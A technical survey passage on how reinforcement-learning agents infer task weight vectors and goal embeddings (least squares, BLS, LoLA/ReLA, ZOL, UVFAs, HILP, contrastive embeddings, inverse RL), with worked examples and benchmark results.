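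An agent that follows the optimal policy for r̂ then loses at most ΔM · Δr of the true return. This policy collects at least as much r̂ as any other, including the best policy for r. It can therefore collect less r than the best policy for r only where r̂ and r disagree, and only to the extent that the two policies visit those states at different rates. Each unit of difference in visits reduces the true return by at most Δr.

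With γ = 0.9, staying in one place forever amounts to 10 discounted visits. With a weight of 0.2, the agent makes 10 visits to N when it should have made 10 to G, so ΔM is 20. The larger of the two reward errors is 0.8, so the bound is 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the actual loss is 10. With a weight of −0.2, the larger error grows to 1.2, but the agent makes the same visits as the best policy, so ΔM and the loss are both zero.

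The visits of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so ΔM can't exceed 2/(1 − γ), which it reaches when the two policies have no states in common. The bound then has the same form as the 2δ/(1 − γ) that Reinke and Alameda-Pineda quote. Least squares minimises only the reward error. Reducing ΔM directly would require knowing which states the best policy visits, and an agent that knew that would not need to infer a vector. The theorem also assumes that the model has an optimal policy for r̂, but pre-training only approximates one.

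### Separating the best states from the rest

Tu and colleagues therefore use a substitute for ΔM. They observe that optimal policies tend to spend more time in high-reward states, and that reward functions which rank states alike tend to lead to similar visits. They describe this as an empirical regularity, with no guarantee. Their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N with all the others. It starts from the least-squares vector and changes it by gradient descent to reduce the *soft-margin loss*

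L(z) = log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z)

where Σ_G and Σ_N add up the states in each set. The exponentials make the loss depend mostly on the states that are most out of place, which are the members of G with the lowest scores and the members of N with the highest. Reducing the loss raises the former and lowers the latter.

On its own, this loss places no limit on how far the scores may drift from the rewards. BLS adds a *trust region*, which is λ times the average squared difference between the new scores and the least-squares scores. In the coffee example, the soft-margin loss is −z + 2z = z, so it always pushes the weight down. The trust region adds 2.5λ(z − 0.2)², and the sum is smallest at z = 0.2 − 1/(5λ). With λ = 10 the weight is 0.18, and the agent still goes to N. With λ = 0.5 it is −0.2, and the agent goes to G. (BLS also rescales z to length 1 after every step, which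 this calculation leaves out.)

In the experiments, BLS and least squares used the same pre-trained networks and the same labelled states (usually 10,000), so any difference in performance comes from the vector. The extra computation took less than 1.5 seconds per task. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues compared five ways of learning the features, including ICVF, which learns them from the predicted outcomes of many possible intentions, and HILP, which places two states closer together when fewer steps separate them.

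| Features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Average | 28.7% | 35.1% |

BLS improves TD-JEPA slightly more than Nakshbandi and colleagues did on the same benchmark by retraining the model with sparse features, and BLS requires no retraining. The gains were smaller, between 0.1 and 6 percentage points, when the agents saw images instead of positions and joint angles. Individual results also varied. BLS raised TD-JEPA's success rate at moving a single cube from 20.3% to 55.9%, but lowered ICVF's from 19.5% to 13.3%.

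Tu and colleagues trained HILP models on a medium-sized maze, varying the number of features and keeping the number of labelled states fixed. This experiment separates the quality of the policies from that of the inferred vector.

| Features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

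With 500 features, the model reached the goal 9.2% of the time with the least-squares weight vector and 79.6% of the time with another vector. It had therefore learned policies that could get around the maze, but least squares selected the wrong ones.

HILP also allows a comparison with *goal-conditioned* learning, in which the agent trains on reaching goals and receives the goal as an input, so it doesn't need to infer a task vector from rewards. On average, goal-conditioned learning succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for BLS and 31.1% for least squares. Much of the apparent disadvantage of reward-based agents on these tasks therefore came from inferring the task vector. BLS did particularly well in several mazes, while goal-conditioned learning was better at some of the object-moving tasks.

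OGBench tasks reward only success. When rewards are dense, so that nearly every state earns some, least squares has more nonzero rewards to fit, and Tu and colleagues found that a strong trust region works best. They defined G as the top 5% of states by reward and set λ so that the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the old one, an angle of about 18 degrees. Averaged over four kinds of features, returns improved on 18 of the 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, and the mean return rose from 563 to 619.

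On HumEnv, a simulated humanoid with 45 movement tasks, BLS also raised the average score from 0.50 with least squares to 0.65, on a scale where an expert scores 1. But least squares was a weak baseline here. An existing shortcut already scored 0.61 by giving high-reward states exponentially more influence, so that a reward of 1 gets about 150 times the weight of a reward of 0.5. Starting from the vector this shortcut produces, BLS reached 0.70.

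For holding a target pose, the best starting point was the model's own representation of the pose, used as the task vector without any regression. It succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 14% for least squares fitted to a reward for closeness to the pose. BLS improved the 50% success rate only to 52%.

### Searching with real rewards

BLS still uses labelled states and doesn't measure the return a vector earns. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) let the agent act in the environment and used the rewards it received to search for a better z. Both of their methods start from the least-squares vector, written z_r below, and leave the pre-trained networks unchanged. The search is manageable because z has at most a few hundred entries, while a policy network has millions of parameters.

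The method called ReLA (residual latent adaptation) splits the value of a policy into two parts:

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a,z)·z_r + Q_res(s,a)

The first part is the value of policy z under the fitted reward φ(s)·z_r. The second is its value under the *residual* r(s) − φ(s)·z_r, the part of the reward that the fit missed. A small extra network learns the second part from experience, and ReLA moves z in the direction that increases the total. This unties the two vectors described in the last section, because the evaluator keeps z_r as its reward weights, with a correction, while the policy selector z moves away from z_r.

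LoLA (lookahead latent adaptation) does not use the extra network. It samples several vectors close to the current one, resets the simulator to the same state for each, and follows each vector's policy for a fixed number of steps. It then moves the current vector towards those whose policies collected more reward. LoLA uses the fitted reward only to estimate the return after the last step. With γ = 0.98, discounting reduces this estimate to 13% of its size after 100 steps and 0.6% after 250, the two horizons that Sikchi and colleagues mention. LoLA therefore selects z almost entirely by the return its policy collects. A physical robot could not use the method in this form, because nobody can reset it to an arbitrary state in the middle of a movement.

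Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved returns by about 10% on the DeepMind Control Suite and by about 40% on HumEnv. ReLA also eventually improved on the least-squares vector, but on some tasks its performance fell at first. It moved much further from z_r than LoLA did, but the two methods earned similar returns on the Control Suite after 300 episodes. Their vectors pointed in different directions, so a reader who compared them might have thought that the agents had different tasks.

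Sikchi and colleagues also investigated why the least-squares vector falls short. They searched for z from a random starting point, over three million training steps, using either the true reward or the fitted one. If pre-training had been perfect, searching with the fitted reward on the original data would have found nothing better than z_r. For two of the three models, though, this search improved the return by about 10–15%, so the policy for z_r was not the best one available for the fitted reward.

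This is a separate reason why a well-chosen z may misdescribe the task. Suppose the true weights for coffee and food are (1, −1), and the regression recovers them exactly. If training produced a poor policy for (1, −1) and a good one for (1, −0.7), a search for the z with the highest return would choose (1, −0.7). Reading that vector as a reward would understate how bad food is, even though the agent estimated the reward correctly.

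When the search used new experience instead of the original data, optimising the fitted reward sometimes lowered the true return. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the features predict rewards less accurately in unfamiliar states. Searching with the true reward gave better results in both settings, so errors in the fit hurt performance, as do errors in the policies.

The advantage of searching with real rewards didn't carry over to OGBench. Tu and colleagues gave LoLA and ReLA 20 episodes per task with the same five kinds of features. LoLA averaged 27.7% and ReLA 20.8%, both below the 28.7% of plain least squares. In one large maze, ReLA reduced TD-JEPA's success rate from 50.7% to zero. The likely reason is that an agent that seldom reaches the goal learns little from 20 attempts, whereas a walking robot gets some information from every step.

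### Estimating the return from recorded data

In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) also choose z by its return, but their method, ZOL, estimates the return without any new experience. For each candidate z, it calculates the ratio of how often the policy for z would visit each recorded state to how often that state appears in the data. It then averages the recorded rewards, weighting each by its state's ratio.

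Suppose 10% of the recorded states are at G, with a reward of 1, and the other 90% are at N, with a reward of 0. If the policy for some z would spend half its time at each, the ratio of its share of visits to the data's share is 0.5/0.1 = 5 at G and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 at N. The estimated average reward is 0.1 × 5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0 = 0.5, which is what the policy would receive. A forward-backward model can supply these ratios without further training, because it has already learned to predict future visits relative to the data. ZOL searches for the z with the highest estimate, and it penalises ratios far from 1 and moves far from the initial vector to stop the search from exploiting errors in the model's predictions.

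The evidence that behaviour improves is mixed. On 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Asadulaev and colleagues report an average return of 627.2, compared with 592.5 for the standard forward-backward vector and 616.9 for LoLA. However, they list separate best settings for each task. In their sweep of settings across all 16 tasks, the averages were between 593 and 597, so most of the gain may depend on tuning the method to each task. On OGBench, they report 47% success, compared with 45% for the standard vector, 42% for LoLA and 39% for ReLA. Tu and colleagues found no average benefit on a slightly different set of OGBench tasks, with 40.2% for ZOL and 40.8% for least squares. ZOL did much better on one object-moving task and much worse in some mazes.

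Asadulaev and colleagues also give an example in which choosing z for its return makes the reward map more accurate. A point moves within a ring, and most of the recorded states lie near the inner edge. The reward forms a pattern on the ring, such as a cross, a square or two circles. The map φ(s)·z is a blur that mainly fits the densely covered inner region when z is the standard vector, whereas the patterns are recognisable with ZOL's vector.

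This result is consistent with the coffee example. There, a single feature could not express the reward, so a better policy required a less accurate description of it. In the ring, the features could express the pattern, but the standard vector did not capture it. The standard method is a shortcut that averages each state's features multiplied by its reward. It matches least squares only when the features are uncorrelated and equally large across the data, so a proper regression might also have recovered some of the pattern. The comparison uses only images, with no measure of error.

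### An accurate reward map with poor behaviour

Even an accurate reward map doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the forecasts can still be wrong. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three HILP agents on a task in which a two-legged robot has to stand. One agent received the robot's physical state and another received images. The third also received images but had a separately trained *encoder*, the network that turns an image into a compact description.

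Across trajectories with low to high returns, the inferred reward φ(s)·z rose with the actual return for all three agents, with a high rank correlation. The inferred value ψ(s,a,z)·z followed the return closely for the agent with physical states and the one with the special encoder. The relation was weaker for the ordinary image-based agent, which also earned less. Its vector described the task about as well as the others' did, but its value forecasts were worse. This shows that a good fit to the reward doesn't guarantee good value forecasts, but the comparison covers a single task, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch occurs.

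Sun and colleagues give a bound for rewards that are linear in the features. If the forecasts are off by at most ε, the agent's value estimates can differ from the best possible values by up to 3‖z‖ε/(1 − γ), where ‖z‖ is a measure of the vector's length. With γ = 0.98 and a vector of length 1, this limit is 150ε, so small forecast errors can lead to large errors in the value estimates even when the vector is exactly right.

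To improve the forecasts, they mask out all but the pixels that most affect the agent's values, and train the encoder to predict the effects of actions from what remains. On one dataset, this raised the two-legged robot's average return from 231 to 396, and to 439 when combined with a more flexible type of policy network. The new encoder also changes the features φ, so better forecasts may not account for the whole improvement.

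### What a tuned vector says about the reward

Anyone who reads φ(s)·z as a reward therefore needs to know how the agent got z. Least squares gives scores that estimate the reward in its original units, but BLS scores lose those units because the method rescales z. The soft-margin loss also ignores differences within each set. If G is the top 5% of states, the loss treats the best state and one that barely qualifies the same, and only the trust region preserves any of the difference between them. The order of G and N is more informative, since the method is designed to enforce it.

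ReLA and LoLA search for a z whose policy does well, whatever reward z appears to describe, so the scores do not have to match the rewards. In the coffee example, −0.2 was such a vector. Suppose we add a third place with no coffee and a reward of 0. The weight of −0.2 gives this place a score of 0, higher than G's −0.2, so an agent using this weight would now go there. The weight produced the right choice between one cup and two, but it did not represent a preference for exactly one cup, and no other weight on this feature could.

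An operator who tunes z can also keep the least-squares vector, using it to describe the reward and the tuned vector to select the policy. If only z was kept, a reader can compare its scores with the true rewards on some labelled states. A poor match is a reason not to read z as the reward, but it doesn't identify the cause, since weak features also produce a poor match.

The similarity between the two vectors does not reliably predict how differently they make the agent behave. In one of the dense-reward tests by Tu and colleagues, where a point had to reach the top right corner of its arena, the tuned vector was only about 18 degrees from the least-squares one, but the return rose from 87 to 710.

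## Goal embeddings in universal value function approximators

Some agents take the task as an input without learning any features or reward weights. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) added a goal g to the value function's inputs, so that a single network V(s,g) estimates the value of every state s for every goal. Most of these networks, called UVFAs, convert the goal into a vector called the *goal embedding*. This embedding resembles a reward weight vector because the value is often its inner product with a vector that describes the state. But the network learns the embedding by fitting values instead of rewards, so anyone reading the task from it has to interpret it differently.

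### Two architectures and two stages of training

The simplest UVFA joins the descriptions of the state and the goal into one long input for an ordinary neural network. This *concatenated* architecture has no separate goal embedding, since it mixes state and goal from the first layer on. In the *two-stream* architecture, one network turns the state into a vector u(s), another turns the goal into a vector e(g) of the same length, and a simple function combines the two. Usually this is the inner product:

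V(s,g) ≈ u(s)·e(g)

Papers often write φ(s) and ψ(g) for the state and goal embeddings, although these are neither features nor successor features. When goals are themselves states, the two networks can share their first layers. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents the two-stream form as standard. In process systems engineering, a goal is often a setpoint, the level at which a controller should hold a quantity.

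Schaul and colleagues train the two streams in two stages:

1. They write the known values into a table with one row per state and one column per goal. They then factorize the table, which means finding a short vector for each row and each column so that the inner products reproduce the entries. This stage ignores what the states and goals look like.
2. They train the state network to output the row vectors and the goal network to output the column vectors.

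After the second stage, the goal network can produce an embedding for a goal that had no column in the table. An optional third stage trains both networks together on the values. In a small grid world, the two-stage procedure was about ten times faster than training directly on the values.

### Three rooms in a line

An environment with three rooms, A, B and C, in a line illustrates the factorization. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring room, and it receives a reward of 0.5 for every step in the goal room. With γ = 0.5, staying there forever has a value of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and the value halves with each step away from the goal room.

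| State | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table is symmetric, so its eigenvectors provide a factorization. An eigenvector is a vector that the table, used as a matrix, only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvalues are about 1.84, 0.75 and 0.41. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every room. With the first two coordinates, the embeddings are

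- A: (0.736, 0.612)
- B: (0.872, 0)
- C: (0.736, −0.612)

Each room has the same vector as a state and as a goal. The first coordinate is largest in the middle, and the second separates left from right. Their inner products give this table:

| State | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The largest error is 0.24, for being in B when B is the goal. The squared errors add up to about 0.17, which is the square of the missing eigenvalue and 4% of the sum of the squared values. Every column still ranks the rooms correctly, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring room with the highest value reaches every goal. One coordinate would not be enough, because B would then have the highest value for all three goals.

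As with reward weights, any invertible mixing of the coordinates fits equally well if the state embeddings change to match. For instance, multiplying the first coordinate of every goal embedding by 10 and dividing that of every state embedding by 10 leaves all nine values the same, but changes which goal is nearest to A. Before the change, B was nearest, at a distance of 0.63, and C was at 1.22. Afterwards, C is nearest, still at 1.22, because B is now at 1.50.

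Distances between goal embeddings therefore mean little unless training fixes the axes and their scale. It is safer to compare two goals by computing u(s)·e(g) for each goal over many states and comparing the values state by state, because mixing does not change these values.

### The experiments of 2015

Schaul and colleagues measured *policy quality* on a scale where random moves score 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100%. In a grid of four rooms, three coordinates were enough to produce recognisable value maps. One separated the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together encoded which room a place was in. As more coordinates were added, policy quality soon reached its optimum while the value errors kept shrinking, as the three-room example suggests.

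*Universal Value Function Approximators* tests new goals in Lava World, a grid where lava kills the agent and doors teleport it to the next room. The networks took images of the room as input, used seven-dimensional embeddings, and trained on a random half of the goals. They produced useful policies for the other half as well. Goals in an unfamiliar part of the environment were much harder. When the training goals covered three of the four rooms in the first grid, policy quality for goals in the fourth was 24% ± 8%. Networks that started from embeddings learned on old goals learned new goals faster, performing well after 1,000 samples instead of 100,000.

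These tests supplied the true values. In a more realistic test, the agent learned 12 value functions from experience, one per goal, and filled the table with them. The mean squared error was 0.6 on those 12 goals and 0.4 on 25 new ones. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, a UVFA built from 29 pellets predicted value maps for five other pellets, and these resembled the maps learned directly. Learning a UVFA from rewards without the intermediate table tended to be unstable. It worked in Lava World with the output γ^‖u − e‖, where ‖u − e‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, provided the agent trained on about a quarter of the state–goal pairs.

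*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) extends the factorization to agents that choose among *options*, ready-made behaviours that run for several steps. One value function rates the options and another rates the actions within an option, so the tables become arrays with three and four dimensions. Factorizing the first array gives one vector each for the state, the goal and the option. Multiplying these vectors entry by entry and summing the products gives the value. With 50 coordinates and training goals in three of four rooms, the agent also reached goals in the fourth room efficiently and outperformed an ordinary UVFA. Arora attributes the difference to the ordinary UVFA having to represent state, option and action in one embedding, even though options that specialise in different rooms have little in common.

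Such an agent has two embeddings for every goal, one per level. Neither can be interpreted without knowing the option, because a negative entry in the option's vector reverses the effect of the matching entry in the goal embedding.

### Why a goal embedding is not a reward weight vector

A reward weight vector describes only the reward, while a goal embedding is fitted to optimal values, which also depend on the environment and on the best policy for the goal. If someone opens a passage between rooms A and C, the reward for being in C stays the same, and so does a weight vector with a single non-zero entry for C. But the value of C from A rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the old goal embeddings no longer fit. A reader who compared the embeddings from before and after might think the goal had changed.

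Reward weights can also be added. If w₁ describes one reward and w₂ another, then w₁ + w₂ describes an agent that receives both. Goal embeddings don't have this property. In room B, goals A and C are each worth 0.5, so adding their embeddings gives a value of 1 even if the factorization is exact. But an agent that earns 0.5 per step in either room can't be in both, so the best it can do is go to one and stay, which is worth 0.5.

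The optimal value for the sum of two rewards can't exceed the sum of their separate optimal values, because one policy has to serve both rewards, whereas each separate value assumes the best policy for that reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a lemma stating this. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) proves the same upper bound for action values when the rewards have non-negative weights. It also limits how far the optimal value can fall below that bound, but this limit is the optimal value of another task, which the agent would have to learn. The paper reviews earlier work on special cases where exact composition is possible, including some combinations of tasks that all end in the same set of states.

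Compression can make the sum even more misleading. The two-dimensional embeddings of A and C add to (1.47, 0), which points in the same direction as the embedding of B. An agent given this vector as its goal would go to the middle room and stay there, earning no reward from either task.

Goal embeddings and reward weight vectors coincide when all goals share one fixed policy and each feature marks one state. For example, an agent that always heads for A, whatever its goal, and starts in B spends one step in B and the rest of its time in A. The values of goals A, B and C are its expected discounted visits to each room multiplied by the reward of 0.5 per step, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The state's vector is then a row of Dayan's successor representation, and the goal's vector is a reward weight vector with one non-zero entry. The values can again be added, so a reward in both A and C is worth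 0.5 + 0 to this agent. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) states more generally that the successor measure of a goal equals the action value for a reward received only at that goal.

A reader who knows how the environment works can also recover the reward from optimal values. In the three rooms, the reward in a state is V(s) minus γ times the value of the best room within reach. The exact column for goal A, (1, 0.5, 0.25), gives rewards of (0.5, 0, 0). The column from the two-dimensional embeddings gives (0.46, 0.18, −0.15), which wrongly implies a reward for being in B and a penalty for being in C. A compressed embedding may therefore be accurate enough to guide the agent but still imply incorrect rewards.

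### Contrastive embeddings

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, obtain goal embeddings without a table of values. They train a classifier to tell real futures from random ones. A positive example pairs a state and action with a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, where longer delays are less likely because of discounting. A negative example pairs them with a future state from elsewhere in the data. The classifier's score is the inner product u(s,a)·e(g). They prove that the best possible score is

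log(Q(s,a,g) / p(g))

where Q is the discounted probability of being at g after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is how common g is in the data.

If a place makes up 1% of the recorded states, 8% of the discounted future after turning left and 2% after turning right, then turning left scores log 8 ≈ 2.1 and turning right scores log 2 ≈ 0.7, so the agent turns left. The place's share of the recorded states, p(g), is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect this choice, but it does affect comparisons between goals. A place that makes up 0.1% of the recorded states and 0.8% of the discounted future after turning left also scores 2.1, although the agent is ten times less likely to be there.

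The data come from episodes with many different goals, so Q describes the average of the policies that collected the data, not the best policy for g. The agent then learns to choose the actions with the highest scores, collects new data and repeats the process.

Adding two contrastive goal embeddings adds the log-probabilities of reaching each goal, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. An action that makes one goal nearly impossible to reach therefore gets a very low score, even if it leads straight to the other. The same action might be the best one if the agent were maximizing the sum of the two rewards.

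Some recent versions replace the inner product with a distance. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the score −‖u(s,a) − e(g)‖. Stretching one coordinate, as in the three-room example, would change these scores, so distances between goal embeddings are less arbitrary. The goal in this method is only part of a state, such as the robot's position, so its embedding contains no information about the posture the robot should have on arrival.

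### Distances that reflect travel time

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, make distance the purpose of the embedding. Their method, HILP, trains a single map φ so that

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ ≈ the smallest number of steps from s to g

A Hilbert space has an inner product, which defines a distance. The example used is ordinary Euclidean space. Rooms A, B and C fit exactly on a line at 0, 1 and 2, so a reader could see directly that C is twice as far from A as B is.

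Distances in a Hilbert space can't exactly match the travel times in many environments. In a ring of four rooms, opposite rooms are two steps apart, so a room one step from both must be embedded exactly halfway between them. The other two rooms both meet this condition, so they would share a point despite being two steps apart. One-way doors cause another problem, because distance is the same in both directions but travel time may not be. Park and colleagues acknowledge both limits, as well as a mismatch between the discounted values used in training and undiscounted travel times. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) bases its embedding on hitting times, the number of steps a policy takes to first reach a goal, and defines when an environment fits into a Hilbert space up to a bounded error.

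The HILP policy trains on random directions z, with a reward for moving in that direction, (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. There are two ways to give it a task. For a general reward, least squares finds one z for the whole episode, with the change in φ as the features. For a goal, the agent points z from its current position to the goal and scales it to length 1:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

This vector changes as the agent moves, and it gives the direction of travel but not the destination. From room A, goals B and C give the same z. To tell which goal the agent is heading for, a reader needs φ(g) or z at several points along the way.

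Park and colleagues prove that moving in this direction is optimal if 4ε + δ < 1, where ε is the largest error in the travel times, in steps, and δ is the largest error in the movements. Even if δ were zero, the proof would require every travel time to be accurate to within a quarter of a step. They therefore let the agent aim for a recorded state about halfway to the goal, where the errors are likely to be smaller, and repeat the halving up to three times. For an ant-like robot in a very large maze, this raised the success rate from 21% to 59% on one dataset, compared with 41% for the best of three methods designed for reaching goals. On four kitchen tasks, it lowered success slightly.

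### Neighbours and clusters

If training makes distances between goal embeddings meaningful, a good first step in interpreting an unfamiliar embedding is to find the nearest known goals. If these are all positions around one doorway, the unknown goal is probably near that doorway. With an ordinary inner-product UVFA, comparing columns of values serves the same purpose.

Larger patterns can also show an environment's layout. Schaul and colleagues projected the embeddings from a one-room Lava World onto a plane and could recognise the room's loop and dead ends. *PF-RL* (2026) makes a similar plot for a robot model that follows language instructions. Goal embeddings from successful attempts at the same task formed compact clusters, well apart from those of other tasks. The method also stores a typical embedding for each task, which lay close to the task's cluster. When an attempt fails, the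 final camera image doesn't show the goal, so the method can measure progress against the stored embedding instead. A reader can use the clusters to identify which known task an embedding belongs to, but a new task has no labelled cluster for comparison.

### How much of the embedding the policy uses

A goal embedding can contain information the policy doesn't use and lack information it needs. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its travel times from every state. In the three rooms, A becomes (0, 1, 2), B becomes (1, 0, 1) and C becomes (2, 1, 0). They prove that this list is enough to choose optimal actions and omits noise that has no effect on reaching the goal. In practice, they train a two-stream value function and give its goal embedding to a separate policy. Average success on 13 OGBench tasks was 41%, compared with 34% when the policy received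 the goal in its original form.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that an embedding can predict the value perfectly and still be useless for choosing an action. In room B, goals A and C both have a value of 0.5, but one requires a step to the left and the other a step to the right. An embedding that depends on the current state and records only the distance to the goal would be the same for both. This doesn't contradict the proof about travel times, because the full lists for A and C differ.

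Hyeon and colleagues instead train the embedding together with the policy, so that it must retain whatever determines the action. Success rose from 16% to 41% on tasks where a robot arm moves three cubes, and it rose from 5% to 53% on another cube task with camera images. In a small grid version, an embedding that recorded only the direction of the goal also worked well. Someone reading this embedding could tell which way the agent should go, but not how far away the goal was.

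Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether policies use the travel times at all. They calculated exact travel times in mazes and compared them with learned embeddings and with codes made of random numbers, one fixed code for each cell of the maze. A random code identifies the goal but says nothing about where it is. For the ant-like robot in a large maze, the success rates were:

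| Goal code | Success |
|---|---|
| Exact travel times | 30.0% ± 8.0 |
| Learned embedding | 32.2% ± 8.9 |
| Random numbers | 31.9% ± 2.4 |

In another test, Sakib and colleagues distorted the travel times until distant goals tended to appear in reverse order, and success fell by at most about 6 points. They conclude that these agents extract little more from the goal than its identity. By contrast, adding the random code to the description of the agent's own position raised success by about 40 points.

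The result is consistent with Hyeon and colleagues' finding, since random codes distinguish all goals while a distance alone makes some of them indistinguishable. It also suggests that, in this maze, learned embeddings do better than raw coordinates, which reached only 15.7%, because they make goals easier to distinguish. The experiments cover navigation from known positions, so policies may use more of the structure in other tasks. But they show that a reader can find an accurate map of travel times in an agent's goal embeddings even when the agent's behaviour hardly depends on that map.

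The goal usually comes from outside the agent. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the standard arrangement: the training procedure draws a goal at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed, and gives it to the policy at every step. Hierarchical agents are an exception because they produce their own subtask vectors. Schaul and colleagues deliberately left open where goals should come from.

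When the goal does come from outside, e(g) depends only on the instruction, so it would be the same even if the policy ignored the instruction. For example, suppose a delivery robot was always given the kitchen as its goal when it started in the east corridor during training. Its policy could learn to go to the kitchen from that corridor without using the goal input. If an operator then asks for the library, the embedding will represent the library, but the robot will drive to the kitchen. Changing the goal while keeping the starting state the same would reveal this problem, but inspecting the embedding would not.

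## Inferring the weight vector from behaviour instead of rewards

An agent's choices, like reward labels, are evidence about its weights. Someone who sees which options the agent takes, and knows which features each option would have brought, can work out the weights that would make those choices the best ones. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It is often the only method available for people and animals, because nobody can read their weights directly. For a successor-feature agent, it gives a second estimate to compare with the stored vector as a test of what the agent values.

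### What a choice reveals

Suppose an agent follows policy A when it could have followed policy B. Under the weights w, the two policies are worth ψ_A·w and ψ_B·w. If the agent chose the better one, then ψ_A·w ≥ ψ_B·w, and therefore

(ψ_A − ψ_B)·w ≥ 0

Suppose the commuter chooses a route of length 4 with 3-star coffee over one of length 6 with 5-star coffee. The difference in features is (−2, −2), so −2w_length − 2w_coffee ≥ 0, or −w_length ≥ w_coffee. The choice shows only that the commuter dislikes length at least as much as they like coffee. It doesn't show that they like coffee, because someone who enjoys walking but hates coffee, with weights of (1, −2), would take the same route.

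More choices narrow the possibilities. The last column below gives the coffee weight when the length weight is −1.

| Route taken (length, coffee) | Route passed up | Constraint | Coffee weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (6, 5) | −w_length ≥ w_coffee | At most 1 |
| (4, 3) | (3, 1) | 2w_coffee ≥ −w_length | At least 0.5 |
| (4, 1) | (7, 5) | −3w_length ≥ 4w_coffee | At most 0.75 |

The first two constraints imply that the commuter doesn't dislike coffee and doesn't like walking. All three leave a coffee weight between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that includes the ratio of the commuter's actual weights, (−1.5, 1).

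Observing more choices never rules out w = 0, because setting w to zero turns every constraint into 0 ≥ 0. An agent that values nothing is indifferent between all options, so whatever it does is optimal. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, because multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change which options are optimal.

Ruling out the all-zero solution requires another assumption. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed searching for the reward that maximises the gap between the best action and the second best. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this method requires a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get if the demonstrator rarely visits some states. In some environments there is also no gap to maximise, because another action is always as good as the best one.

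Most later methods assume instead that the agent chooses at random but favours better actions:

P(a|s) = exp(ψ(s,a)·w) / Σ_b exp(ψ(s,b)·w)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. With weights of (−1.5, 1), the commuter's first two routes are worth −3 and −4, so the commuter takes the shorter one on 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% of mornings. Zero weights would predict 50%, so the observed frequency now counts against them.

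The frequency also turns the inequality into an equation. A share of 73% means that the values differ by 1, so −2w_length − 2w_coffee = 1. If the commuter picks (4, 3) over (3, 1) on 62% of mornings, those values differ by 0.5, so w_length + 2w_coffee = 0.5. The only weights that satisfy both equations are (−1.5, 1). The observer therefore learns more from occasional mistakes than from perfect consistency. If the commuter never took the longer route, the fit to that choice would keep improving as the weights grew without limit.

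### Matching features without finding the weights

An observer who only wants to imitate an expert may not need the weights. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng made *feature matching* a standard approach in 2004. If the reward is linear in the features, the expert's return exceeds the learner's by (ψ_E − ψ_L)·w, where ψ_E and ψ_L are their successor features from the start of an episode. If the learner matches the expert's successor features, this difference is zero for every w, so the learner does as well as the expert on the expert's task, whatever it was.

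Earlier methods usually achieved this through a game. An adversary chooses the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert, the learner trains on those weights, and the two repeat the process. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, observe that the adversary's best choice of a given length has a simple formula. For length 1, it is

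w* = (ψ_E − ψ_L) / ‖ψ_E − ψ_L‖

The learner can therefore calculate w* directly, change its policy to increase ψ_L·w*, and update w* as it improves.

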